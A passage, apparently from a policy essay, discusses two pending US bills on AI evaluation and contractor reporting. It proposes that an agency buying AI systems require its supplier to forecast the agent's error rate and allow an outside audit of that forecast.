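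Testing whether existing measures work is close to the forecasting target, and would be a good use of public money. But under the bill, only a company and the centre could see that company's confidential material. The centre could publish combined figures without names. The benefits office might then learn that a certain test predicts failures poorly on average, but not whether the test predicted them for the model the office wants to buy.

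The other bill, proposed in October by senators from both parties, would have the defence secretary set new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If contractors had to report how often their models fail in use, researchers could compare those figures with the results of earlier tests.

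Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. Agencies that buy AI systems can act before either bill passes. The benefits office could require its supplier to submit a forecast of the agent's error rate, report every update, and let an outside team publish how the forecast compared with the audit.
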